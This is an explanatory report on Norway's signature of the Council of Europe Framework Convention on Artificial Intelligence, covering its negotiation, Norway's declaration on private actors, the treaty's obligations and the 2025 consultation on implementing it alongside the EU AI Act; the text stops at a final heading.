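# Norway and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: signature, obligations and the path to ratification

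## How the treaty was negotiated and what part Norway took, 2019 to May 2024

Norway signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (treaty no. 225, "the Convention") on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The Convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and sets out what states must do to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The other signatories that day were the European Union, Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Montenegro, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to an EU document in Danish on eu.dk. Norway added a declaration that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors as well as public authorities. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, carries the text under the title *Kaderverdrag van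 de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*.

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. Its aim, according to the Convention's preamble, is greater unity among its members, based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). It is often confused with the EU, a separate body of 27 members that can pass laws binding them. The Council of Europe works mainly through treaties, and each state decides for itself whether to join one. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the members' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the decisions, and a Parliamentary Assembly drawn from the national parliaments gives opinions.

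A state that signs the Convention endorses the text and signals that it intends to join, but it does not become a party. It formally agrees to be bound when it later ratifies. The EU signed in September 2024 and ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the English version of the Dutch register (Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). As of late October 2026, Norway had signed but not ratified.

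Norway signed the Convention itself because the EU could not sign on its behalf. The EU signed as a bloc, under a Council decision of 28 August 2024, so no individual EU country appears among the first-day signatories. Digi.no's news report *Norge har signert juridisk bindende KI-traktat* imprecisely describes "the EU countries" as signing. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its internal market through the EEA Agreement, as do Iceland and Liechtenstein. The agreement requires all three to adopt EU laws relevant to the market, but it gives the EU no power to enter treaties for them. Iceland and Liechtenstein also signed the Convention separately, Liechtenstein in February 2025.

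### From feasibility study to treaty text

In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up a preparatory body, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible (Council of Europe, *First meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*). Representatives of what were then 47 member states met in Strasbourg from 18 to 20 November 2019 and elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair (meeting report, Council of Europe 2019). In October 2020, before CAHAI had answered the feasibility question, the Parliamentary Assembly called for a binding instrument, possibly a convention open to non-member states, that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems and address everyone involved with them, including companies.

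In 2021 the Committee of Ministers created a successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft the text. Its mandate allowed for a binding instrument of general principles and further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors. The CAI held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, according to *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024). Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic parliamentarian, attended several of them for the Assembly and later wrote its committee report on the draft.

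Thomas Schneider, a Swiss official, chaired the first meeting in Rome. The agenda for the second, later in 2022, included the presentation and first reading of a "zero draft" (Council of Europe, 2022). By February 2023 delegates had reached the preamble, the final clauses and the follow-up mechanism, according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed at the Council*. In May 2023 the heads of state and government met in Reykjavík and promised to finish the Convention "as a priority" (Council of Europe, *Artificial intelligence*). The second reading ended in December 2023, leaving the third and last for early 2024.

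All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in the talks, along with the EU and 11 non-member states, which Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty* lists. Five of the 11 are observers to the Council of Europe (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States). The other six were Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. The European Commission negotiated for the EU. *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), by ICC, a business observer, says the Commission's representatives "contributed actively" at the January 2023 plenary. Civil society groups also took part. *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of* (2022), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that several of them urged governments on the opening day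 to write a framework that "truly protects" human rights. ECNL represented the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs in the talks.

Only potential parties to the treaty could join the drafting group, which met before each plenary. Ævarsdóttir could submit written proposals and speak about them, as civil society representatives could, but she could not attend the drafting sessions. She complains that the drafting group settled some compromises, particularly on scope, at the very last stage, and that the plenary had "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

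The CAI sent its text to the Committee of Ministers on 15 March 2024. Five days later the ministers' deputies passed it to the Parliamentary Assembly, which had until its April session to respond. The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page.

### The dispute over private companies

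The compromise on scope that Ævarsdóttir had in mind concerned the main quarrel of the negotiation: whether the treaty should bind states to regulate private companies, or only to govern what public authorities do with AI. The draft that the CAI published on 18 December 2023, in Council of Europe (2023), still had three competing versions of Article 3:

- Option A applied the Convention to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It drew no line between public and private.
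- Option B applied the Convention to public authorities and those acting for them. For private entities, each party would only undertake "to take appropriate steps" towards realising it.
- Option C started from the broad scope of Option A but split the duties in a later chapter. States would take all appropriate measures, legislation included, for the public sector, and would address private-sector risks "progressively".

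The text the CAI finished three months later, printed in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), is closest to Option B. Each party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by "other appropriate measures". Norway's later commitment rests on this declaration. None of the three December options contained one, so it entered the scope article in the last three months of the talks, which fits Ævarsdóttir's account of a late deal. The final version is firmer than Option C in one respect, because it omits the word "progressively".

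The record only partly shows who supported which option. The December draft does not attribute its options to governments. Ævarsdóttir's report lists the Assembly, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and CAHAI as supporters of full coverage. It is less direct about the other side, but its draft opinion mentions "non-member States that may choose not to apply" the obligations to private actors, so her committee evidently expected the reluctance to come from outside Europe.

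The committee objected that treating private firms differently "creates a significant loophole", because they develop and deploy many AI systems. It also said that letting each party choose its own method makes it hard to know in advance what the treaty requires of anyone. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, the committee argued, states already have a duty to protect people against abuses by private actors, and a new human rights treaty should not require less. That argument is strong for the 46 members, which are bound by the court's judgments, but much weaker for the United States or Japan. The committee also cited the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which address all states but are not binding.

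Defenders of the compromise reply that a treaty with full private coverage would have lost the non-European states, and with them most of the reason for negotiating outside the EU. The draft opinion agrees with much of this. It lists "global reach" among the treaty's merits and accepts that the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions, though the resulting provisions are often "very general and abstract". On the day of adoption, the Council of Europe's Secretary General also emphasised the treaty's reach, calling it a standard "supported by states in different continents", in a statement reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024).

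It is harder to say whether a stricter text would have driven any state away. The draft opinion names no state that threatened to leave. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Their signatures show that they could accept the final text, but not whether they would have rejected a stricter one. None of the four had ratified the treaty by late October 2026.

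The committee asked all member states to declare, when ratifying, that they would apply the treaty's principles and obligations in full to private actors. It proposed no amendment to the clause on private actors, and hoped that reporting duties and peer pressure would lead the remaining states to do the same over time. Norway made the declaration five months later, when it signed the treaty, before ratification.

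### National security and other late changes

National security caused a similar but smaller dispute. The December draft had four versions of an exemption. The loosest protected whatever measures a state "determines are necessary" for its security. The tightest let a state restrict particular provisions only where necessary to protect "essential" interests. Under the March text, a party need not apply the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The March text omits the word "essential", and what three of the December versions framed as a condition ("if such activities are conducted...") is now an understanding. National defence is excluded from the treaty entirely. Ævarsdóttir's committee wanted to delete the defence exclusion and return to something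 close to the tightest December wording on national security.

Several other provisions were removed or weakened over the same three months. An article on protecting whistleblowers, still in brackets in December, was removed. So was an article on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment, though the preamble still mentions both. The December draft required states to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on unacceptable uses of AI, while the March draft required them only to "assess the need" for one. The committee asked for all three provisions to be restored. How much these changes matter depends on how one reads the treaty's "framework" character, since further instruments were expected to fill in the detail, according to the draft opinion itself.

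### Norway at the table

Norway sent lawyers from its Ministry of Justice and Public Security. The only Norwegian at the first plenary, in April 2022, was Anette Ødelien, a legal adviser in the ministry's Department of Legislation, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022). (The French half of the entry places her at the Norwegian digitalisation agency, probably by mistake, since later lists give the Justice Ministry in both languages.) She was also Norway's sole delegate at the third plenary in January 2023 (Council of Europe, *List of Participants*, 2023), the fifth in April (Council of Europe, 2023) and the eighth in December (Council of Europe, *List of Participants*, 2023).

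Norway's delegation grew to three people as the talks neared their end. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the ninth plenary, in January 2024, includes a second Justice Ministry official alongside Ødelien. Its *List of Participants* (2024) for the tenth and closing plenary, in March, adds a deputy director general. At that session Finland had four people, Denmark two, Sweden one, Iceland none and the United Kingdom 14. In April 2022, Finland and Estonia were marked as members of the Bureau, the small group that steers the committee, but Norway was not.

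These records show that one ministry attended steadily, but they do not show where Norway stood on private companies or national security. The delegate lists do not include what anyone argued, and the December draft does not identify who proposed each option. The declaration of September 2024 does not settle the question either, because a government can accept the fuller obligation for itself without having pressed it on others.

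Norway's national AI strategy dates from 2020. *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government*, by the state auditor, Riksrevisjonen, groups it with documents that stress digitalisation as a way to make the public sector more effective. By early 2024, Norway's domestic AI policy was focused mainly on the EU AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. On 12 January, Karianne Tung, the minister of digitalisation and public governance, replied to 20 proposals on AI from six members of the Storting, Norway's parliament. In her letter, included in Stortinget's *Representantforslag om Norges neste steg for kunstig intelligens* (2024), she wrote that the government was working to have the AI Act apply in Norway at the same time as in the EU, with a national supervisory authority in place.

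The 15-page letter touches on Nordic cooperation, schools, data centres and foreign influence operations. It does not mention the Council of Europe negotiations, although the ninth plenary was to open 11 days later. The omission should not carry much weight, since none of the 20 proposals asked about the talks. *KI-forordningen og norsk politikk* (Hafskjold, 2024), a set of slides for a talk on the AI Act and Norwegian policy given two days before the Convention's adoption, does not mention the treaty either, though slides are a poor guide to what a speaker said.

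The Justice Ministry was involved in both tracks. In June 2023 the government had set up a working group, led by the ministry, to plan for the AI Act and consider whether Norway needed its own AI rules. According to Tung's letter, the group concluded that Norwegian law was mostly technology-neutral, so it applied whether or not anyone had used an AI system, and that each sector could deal with gaps as they appeared.

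## What Norway signed in Vilnius: the obligations and the declaration on private actors

Norway signed the Convention in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is one of ten signatories listed in the Council of Europe's announcement that day (Council of Europe, 2024). Justice ministers were in the city for a conference on accountability for international crimes in Ukraine, and the treaty was to open for signature before the conference, according to the Council of Europe's *Justice Ministers discuss accountability for crimes committed in Ukraine*. Montenegro, which the EU document on eu.dk also counts as a signatory, did not sign until 5 November, according to the Dutch register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

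The signatories for the larger powers are easy to identify. The United States sent Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state (US State Department, 2024). Shabana Mahmood, the Lord Chancellor, signed for the United Kingdom (British government release, Publicnow, 2024). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU (EEAS, *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention*, 2024).

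There is little on record about Norway's signing. The Council of Europe does not name the person who signed for Norway. *Key developments following the AI Act*, by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, gives the date and the occasion. Digi.no quoted the British minister but nobody from the Norwegian government. The best evidence of what Norway meant by signing is therefore the one-sentence declaration it filed with its signature, which can only be understood alongside the treaty's articles.

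### How the treaty binds a state

The Convention's duties fall on states. Article 1 requires each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to the treaty, and to scale them to the severity and likelihood of harm (Council of Europe, 2024). The word "maintain" matters for Norway because laws already in force can count.

The drafters' explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is the best guide to how much freedom they meant to leave the parties, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention. They meant to leave a lot, since measures can include guidance, circulars, case law and even steps with no legal force. The convention aims to make existing human rights effective where AI is used, and the drafters write that no provision is intended to create new ones.

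Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce results, such as a forecast, a text or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. The drafters took the wording from the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. They wanted to separate AI from simpler software that only executes rules written by people. States may make the definition more precise in national law but may not narrow it.

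The treaty covers activities "within the lifecycle" of such systems. The explanatory report lists eight stages as examples, from planning and data collection through testing and deployment to retirement. A state that supervised only finished products would therefore leave some of the covered activities unsupervised.

### General duties and principles

Article 4 requires each state to take measures to ensure that AI activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations under international and domestic law. The drafters call this an obligation of result, meaning that a state can choose its means as long as the outcome conforms. For Norway, the most important of these obligations come from the European Convention on Human Rights.

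Article 5 is softer because it requires states to take measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. States must also seek to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters mention cybersecurity against foreign election interference and action against disinformation as possible measures, but add that the article does not change existing standards on freedom of expression.

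Under Article 6, each state implements the principles in a way that suits its own legal system. The seven principles vary in strength:

| Article | What the state must do | Room it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Human dignity and autonomy | Adopt or maintain measures to respect both | Free choice of measures; no specific test |
| 8. Transparency and oversight | Ensure "adequate" requirements, including on identifying AI-generated content | Depends on context and risk; the state may weigh trade secrets, privacy and security against disclosure |
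| 9. Accountability | Ensure accountability for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Civil, criminal and administrative liability can all serve |
| 10. Equality | Act "with a view to ensuring" equality and non-discrimination, and aim to overcome inequalities | Follows the state's existing obligations |
| 11. Privacy | Ensure protection of privacy and personal data, with effective safeguards | Existing data protection law can serve |
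| 12. Reliability | Promote reliable systems and trust in their outputs | Only "as appropriate"; quality and security requirements are optional |
| 13. Safe innovation | Enable supervised environments for testing AI | States are only "called upon" to do this, as appropriate |

The Explanatory Report is most detailed on transparency. It names healthcare, finance, immigration, border services and criminal justice as fields where people need to understand why a system reached its result, and suggests that an explanation could be a list of the factors the system considers. It also accepts that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular output, so what a state can demand depends on what is technically possible at the time. Negotiators dropped a separate article on whistleblowers in the last months of the talks, but the report's discussion of transparency describes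 protecting them from retaliation as "one option, in some cases".

### Remedies, safeguards and risk management

Articles 14 and 15 are the most concrete part of the treaty for an individual. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires the state to ensure that the relevant information is documented, given to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, made available to the people affected. The information must be enough for them to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

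Article 15 adds procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. The drafters give the example of human review, before or after a decision, by someone with the competence and authority to carry it out. States must also "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people are told when they are dealing with an AI system. A chatbot on a government website would probably trigger this duty. The duty would not apply where it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI system, or where notice would defeat the purpose of a police operation.

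How much these obligations require depends on two thresholds that each state applies itself. The state decides whether a system's effect on human rights is "significant" and defines "substantially informed", as long as its definition is consistent with its human rights obligations. The general duty to provide remedies in Article 14 also extends only as far as the state's existing international obligations require. A government could therefore read these articles narrowly without openly breaching them, though it would have to defend that reading to the other parties. The main dispute in the 2025 consultation was whether Norwegian law already meets the two articles.

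Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must:

- take account of the system's context and intended use, and of how severe and likely the harm is
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake
- apply repeatedly over the system's life, with monitoring and documentation
- require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes

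A state can do this by sorting systems into risk categories in legislation, by requiring developers and users to carry out assessments, or both. It may limit the assessments to categories it has defined in advance, so Article 16 does not require every small business with an AI tool to write an impact assessment.

Under the same article, each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides which uses are incompatible and whether a milder measure would be enough, so it could comply without banning anything, provided it had seriously considered the question. The explanatory report reserves bans for unacceptable risks and recommends procedures for reviewing and possibly reversing them.

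### Reporting and oversight

Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, which consists of the treaty's member governments, within two years of joining and periodically after that. Article 24 requires the report to cover what the state has done about private companies as well as public authorities. The Conference decides the report's format and can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. The treaty creates no court, and Article 29 has parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

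The treaty's wording on domestic oversight is stricter. Article 26 requires at least one mechanism to oversee compliance, and it must work independently and impartially with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state may use existing bodies, such as a data protection authority, or create a new one. The commentary interprets "independently" fairly flexibly, allowing oversight units inside government bodies if they are sufficiently distant from the people they oversee. Norway would therefore not necessarily need a new agency, but it would need to show that whatever it designated could cover the whole treaty.

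### What falls outside

The drafters borrowed the blanket exclusion of national defence from the Council of Europe's own statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

The national security exception depends on the purpose of an activity rather than on who carries it out, and human rights law still applies to exempt activities. If an agency uses one system both for national security and for something else, the treaty covers the other use. The treaty also covers ordinary police work against crime, as long as national security is not at stake.

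This matters in Norway because some of the EU AI Act's rules on policing may fall outside the EEA Agreement. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) points out in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025) that limits on police use of AI could still follow from the Framework Convention and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The treaty exempts research and development until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It could therefore apply to a hospital that tried out an experimental diagnostic model on patients before the model was on sale. Once a developer releases a system, even its earlier design and development should in principle comply with the treaty, according to the explanatory report.

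### Public authorities, private actors and the choice in Article 3

Article 3(1) sorts AI activities by who carries them out.

1. The activity must belong to the lifecycle of an AI system and have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Otherwise the treaty does not apply.
2. If a public authority carries it out, or a private actor on its behalf, the state must apply the Convention and has no choice to make. "Public authority" includes municipalities and private persons exercising official powers. Contractors providing public services count as acting on an authority's behalf.
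3. If any other private actor carries it out, the state must address the risks, either by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which.

The third step is the compromise that settled the dispute over private companies. A state cannot ignore these companies under either choice. The drafters write that a state must do more than acknowledge the risks, and that this duty is binding even though it does not necessarily require new legislation. A state may rely on administrative or voluntary measures, but it may not use the choice to limit its existing international obligations.

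Norway took the first option, declaring that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors", according to the text reproduced on Overheid.nl. Besides the duties described above, those chapters (Articles 4 to 22) include provisions on children and people with disabilities, public consultation and digital skills.

Norway was the only signatory to file a declaration that day, though Article 3 also allows a state to wait until it ratifies. As of 23 October 2026, 18 of the 21 signatories had still not declared a choice. On the day of the signing, the US State Department described the treaty as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments", which leaves out the private actors covered by Norway's declaration.

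The declaration commits Norway to having measures for private actors on each subject in the chapters it refers to, with the same discretion over thresholds and methods that Norway has for public authorities. It does not let a customer invoke the Convention directly against a company, because those chapters consist of duties on states. The two options differ little in legal form, since the drafters allow non-binding measures under both. The main difference is that a state choosing the first must account for its measures on each subject in those chapters.

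### The EU's and Ukraine's declarations

The EU also chose the first option when it ratified on 15 May 2026, but specified that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the EU AI Act. It added that other EU law may contribute. A draft of the declaration was already attached to the Commission's 2025 proposal on eu.dk, and the declaration appears again in the Council of the EU's *Rådets afgørelse om indgåelse på Den Europæiske Unions vegne af Europarådets rammekonvention* (2025), dated 22 July.

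Norway's promise is broader as worded. The EU's covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, whereas Norway's covers their activities without qualification. The EU can also argue that it keeps its promise by complying with the AI Act. Norway named no law, so if the AI Act turns out to cover less than Chapters II to VI, Norway has nothing in its text to excuse the gap. In the University of Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), legal researchers argue that the Act does cover less than those chapters.

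Article 27 reduces this difference somewhat. EU members apply EU rules on these matters among themselves, and so do other parties "to the extent that they are bound by such rules". The explanatory report ties that phrase to participation in the EU's internal market, and Norway participates through the EEA Agreement. But the clause covers only relations between states that share those rules, so the Convention would apply in full between Norway and any other party, such as the United Kingdom if it ratified.

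Ukraine took the second option when it signed on 15 May 2025, declaring that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private entities without naming any. (A separate declaration excludes territory under Russian occupation for the time being.) Ukraine is a member of the Council of Europe, so its choice goes against the opinion of the Parliamentary Assembly committee, which urged every member state to accept full coverage when ratifying. Parties can amend their declarations at any time, and the drafters expect states that take the second option to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector changes.

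### A bank's credit-scoring system under each choice

Suppose a private bank in Norway refuses someone a mortgage because of an AI model's score. A model that learns from past loans to predict default counts as AI under Article 2, though a system whose scoring rules were all written by hand probably would not. The explanatory report lists creditworthiness decisions among the uses that could lead to human rights violations, so the first step of Article 3(1) is easy to satisfy. Because the bank is neither a public authority nor acting for one, how the convention applies to it depends on Norway's declaration.

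Once Norway is a party, its choice would require it to have measures covering the bank under every relevant obligation. Discrimination and data protection law would provide some of them. Norway would also need rules or other arrangements for assessing and documenting the model's risks, and for adequate transparency, perhaps through a list of the factors behind a score. If Norway judged that the system significantly affected human rights, the applicant should be able to get enough information to contest the refusal and have an authority to complain to. Norway could conclude that a mortgage refusal does not reach that threshold, but that conclusion would have to be consistent with its human rights obligations.

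A state that made Ukraine's choice would still have to address the risk that such a model discriminates or makes errors nobody can correct. It might do so with existing consumer law and a voluntary code for banks. The declaration would not apply Article 14 to the bank, so the Convention itself would not require the state to secure an explanation for the applicant. The applicant might well have that right anyway, for example under data protection law.

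The EU's version leads to the AI Act. Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems. Once those rules apply, someone refused a loan will be fairly well protected. The University of Oslo researchers' objection concerns people affected by AI systems outside that annex, such as patients whose doctors use AI in a medical device.

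If the lender were a public body, these differences would not matter, because the state would have to apply the Convention to the same model whatever it had declared about private actors.

### What signature alone binds Norway to

Norway would have these obligations as a party. As a signatory, it has a much more limited duty under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Asia Pacific Forum explains that a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to join.

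Norway appears not to be a party to the Vienna Convention. If so, Article 18 can bind it only as customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding. International lawyers widely treat Article 18 as custom, since it follows from the general duty of good faith. The Convention's preamble, on lagen.nu, affirms that custom continues to govern questions the treaty does not regulate, but this does not prove that Article 18 is custom. If the lawyers are right, Norway has been under the Article 18 duty since 5 September 2024, although the extent of that duty is less settled.

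In practice, signature probably requires little of Norway. A government would have to do something drastic to defeat the Convention's purpose, such as authorising AI surveillance that violated human rights, and Norway's human rights obligations already forbid that. Norway does not have to designate an oversight body, provide remedies or report to anyone as a signatory. The drafters merely encourage the parties to invite signatories to share information on what they are doing.

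The private-actor declaration does not bind Norway yet either. It states what Norway will do under Article 3, which binds Norway only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. Since a state may file its declaration at ratification, and parties may amend theirs later, Norway could probably still switch to "other appropriate measures". That would be politically awkward, because Norway volunteered for the fuller commitment on the first day.

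Norway could also end the interim duty by making clear that it will not ratify. The Asia Pacific Forum gives the example of the United States, which announced its "withdrawal" from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change after signing but not ratifying it. Norway has instead moved towards ratifying the Convention, and the Ministry asked for views on doing so in June 2025.

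## The 2025 consultation on whether Norwegian law is enough

On 30 June 2025 Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance ("the Ministry") published a draft act on artificial intelligence, KI-loven, and asked for comments by 30 September. The bill is short because it makes the EU AI Act Norwegian law by reference. Norway did the same with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and NIM, the national human rights institution, thought that had worked well. The Ministry also asked for views on ratifying the Convention. Its position was that the bill would be enough to fulfil the treaty without changes to other Norwegian law.

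Ratification was something of a side issue in the consultation. The Ministry asked respondents eight specific questions, on supervision, penalties, geographical scope and terminology. None concerned the Convention, judging by the list in *Juss og rettssikkerhet. Fra regulering til etterlevelse*, the response from Juristforbundet, the Norwegian lawyers' association.

The details of the Ministry's reasoning below come from responses that cite its consultation paper, mainly the one by six legal scholars at the University of Oslo. The scholars criticize the paper, but they also quote it and accept several of its points.

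### The bill and its supervisor

Three months earlier, the government had chosen Nkom, the Norwegian Communications Authority, to coordinate supervision with the authorities for each sector. The Ministry announced the choice on 26 March in a press release, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). The minister, Karianne Tung, wanted the act in force from late summer 2026, but it was still not in place on 2 August that year, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026).

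The bill would let supervisors fine public bodies as well as companies, and impose penalties that continue until the offender complies. The Ministry proposed no criminal penalties. The bill would also let the government extend the act to the continental shelf, where Norway's offshore oil and gas industry operates.

The choice of supervisor also matters for the Convention, because Article 26 requires independent oversight. The Ministry thought the AI Act's rules on independence were sufficient. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud, Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), wanted the law to bar ministries from instructing Nkom, just as the government had proposed to do in its planned digital services act. The Ombud was thinking of cases where a state agency itself uses a high-risk system. The Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), also asked for an independent supervisor and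 appeals body. Juristforbundet accepted the Ministry's view on condition that Nkom got enough money and expertise and that appeals did not go to a ministry. The Ministry also intended to keep appeals out of ministries' hands. Juristforbundet was unsure whether Nkom could cope with the tasks it already had.

A more basic difficulty is that Nkom would supervise compliance with the AI Act, while Article 26 concerns compliance with the Convention. Wherever the Act covers less than the Convention, Norway would need another body to oversee the difference. The Convention allows several bodies to share the work, so the data protection authority or the Ombud could take part.

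Article 77 of the AI Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documentation, but they can request tests only of high-risk systems. The Ministry's examples of such bodies included NIM and the labour inspectorate but not the Ombud, which assumed the omission was a mistake.

### The Ministry's argument

The Ministry's case for needing no further legislation ran roughly as follows:

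1. The Convention contains a few concrete duties that Norwegian law does not meet in every situation. The Ministry's examples were an effective way to complain, in Article 14(2)(c), and notice that one is dealing with an AI system, in Article 15(2).
2. The AI Act fills those gaps. Article 85 lets people complain to a supervisor, and Article 50 requires that users learn when they are interacting with AI.
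3. In the public sector, the remaining rights to information and complaint largely follow from the Public Administration Act and sector laws. Those laws are technology-neutral, so they apply whether or not an agency uses AI.
4. The bill makes the AI Act Norwegian law, so Norway will meet the Convention by passing it.

The general approach is sound, because the Convention lets a state "maintain" existing measures and does not require a separate AI statute. But the argument from administrative law covers only public bodies, and Norway has declared that it will apply the same obligations to private actors. For private companies, the Ministry has to rely on the AI Act and whatever other law applies.

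The two examples in the first step also leave out much of Articles 14 and 15. Article 14(2) requires the state to ensure that people have the information they need to contest a decision and somewhere to take the complaint. The Oslo scholars' objection is mainly about that information.

### Where the AI Act is narrower

The scholars accept that Articles 85 and 50 of the Act largely fulfil the two duties the Ministry named. They object that the Ministry never assessed whether Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, satisfies the rest of Article 14 of the Convention.

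| Subject | The Convention | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that one is dealing with AI | Article 15(2), as appropriate | Article 50, for systems that interact directly with people |
| Information that AI played a part in a decision | Article 14, for any system that could significantly affect human rights | Article 26(11), for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| Explanation | Article 14, enough to contest a decision the system made or substantially informed | Article 86, for Annex III systems other than critical infrastructure |
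| Complaint | Article 14(2)(c), to a competent authority | Article 85, to a supervisor, about a breach of the Act |

The text in the European Commission's *Article 86* sets further conditions on the right to an explanation. The user of the system must have made a decision based on its output, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU law also takes precedence over this right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, explains that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already entitle the person to an explanation.

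The Ombud also points out that suppliers of systems for the uses in Annex III can decide for themselves that their product is not high-risk, which it calls the Act's greatest weakness. If a supplier does so and nobody corrects it, the right to an explanation and the other high-risk rules don't apply.

The narrow reach of Article 86 also limits Article 85, which lets a person complain that someone has broken the Act. Someone with no right to an explanation under the Act cannot complain of being refused one, so the scholars conclude that Article 85 does not satisfy the Convention for people outside Articles 26(11) and 86. They are right about the Act, though Norwegian law may offer such people another route.

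Risk assessment has a similar mismatch. The Ombud points out that Article 27 of the Act, which requires assessments of effects on fundamental rights, exempts most private employers and much of the financial sector. This is probably less of a problem for ratification, because Article 16 of the Convention lets a state limit assessments to categories it has defined in advance.

### A patient in a public hospital and in a private clinic

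The scholars' example is a patient whose doctor uses AI classed as a medical device. Such a system can be high-risk under the Act, but by way of Annex I, which lists product safety laws. The manufacturer then has to meet strict requirements, while the patient gets neither notice under Article 26(11) nor an explanation under Article 86. (Emergency triage systems are an exception, since Annex III lists them.)

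The Ombud uses an example from the European network of equality bodies to illustrate how a product can satisfy the Act and still discriminate. In the example, a system examines pictures of moles for signs of cancer. If it works badly on dark skin, the manufacturer can define its purpose as finding cancer in people with light skin, or set a lower accuracy target for everyone else. A patient with dark skin could then get a reassuring result, and her doctor could agree with it, before the mole turns out to be malignant.

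The Convention would apply in a public hospital regardless of what Norway had declared about private actors. Norway would have to decide whether the system could significantly affect human rights, and it would find it hard to deny that a cancer test that works worse for some ethnic groups could do so. The patient would then need enough information to contest the assessment and an authority to complain to.

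Norwegian law already gives her the second of these, independently of the AI Act. The Patient and User Rights Act of 1999 lets her complain to the county governor if the hospital has breached her rights under that act, and ask the supervisory authorities to examine whether her care was sound.

Her right to information is less certain. The 1999 act entitles patients to see their medical records and to receive the information they need to understand their condition and the content of their care. "The content of their care" could include software that helped with the diagnosis, but this is not explicit in the act, and a hospital might well think that explaining the diagnosis is enough.

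The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions, but mainly when no human had a real part in them. Here a doctor made the decision, so the patient has a weaker case than if the doctor had simply approved whatever the system produced.

The Public Administration Act probably adds little, because its duty to give reasons applies to formal administrative decisions, and a diagnosis is not normally one. The general law the Ministry relied on for the public sector therefore helps this patient less than health law does.

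Not much changes if she goes to a private clinic instead. The 1999 act and the GDPR also cover private health care. The Public Administration Act no longer applies, but it hardly helped her in the hospital. The main difference is why the Convention applies. If the public health service pays the clinic to treat her, the clinic is probably acting on behalf of a public authority. If she pays for herself, Norway's declaration brings the clinic under Articles 14 and 15.

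### How far the objection succeeds
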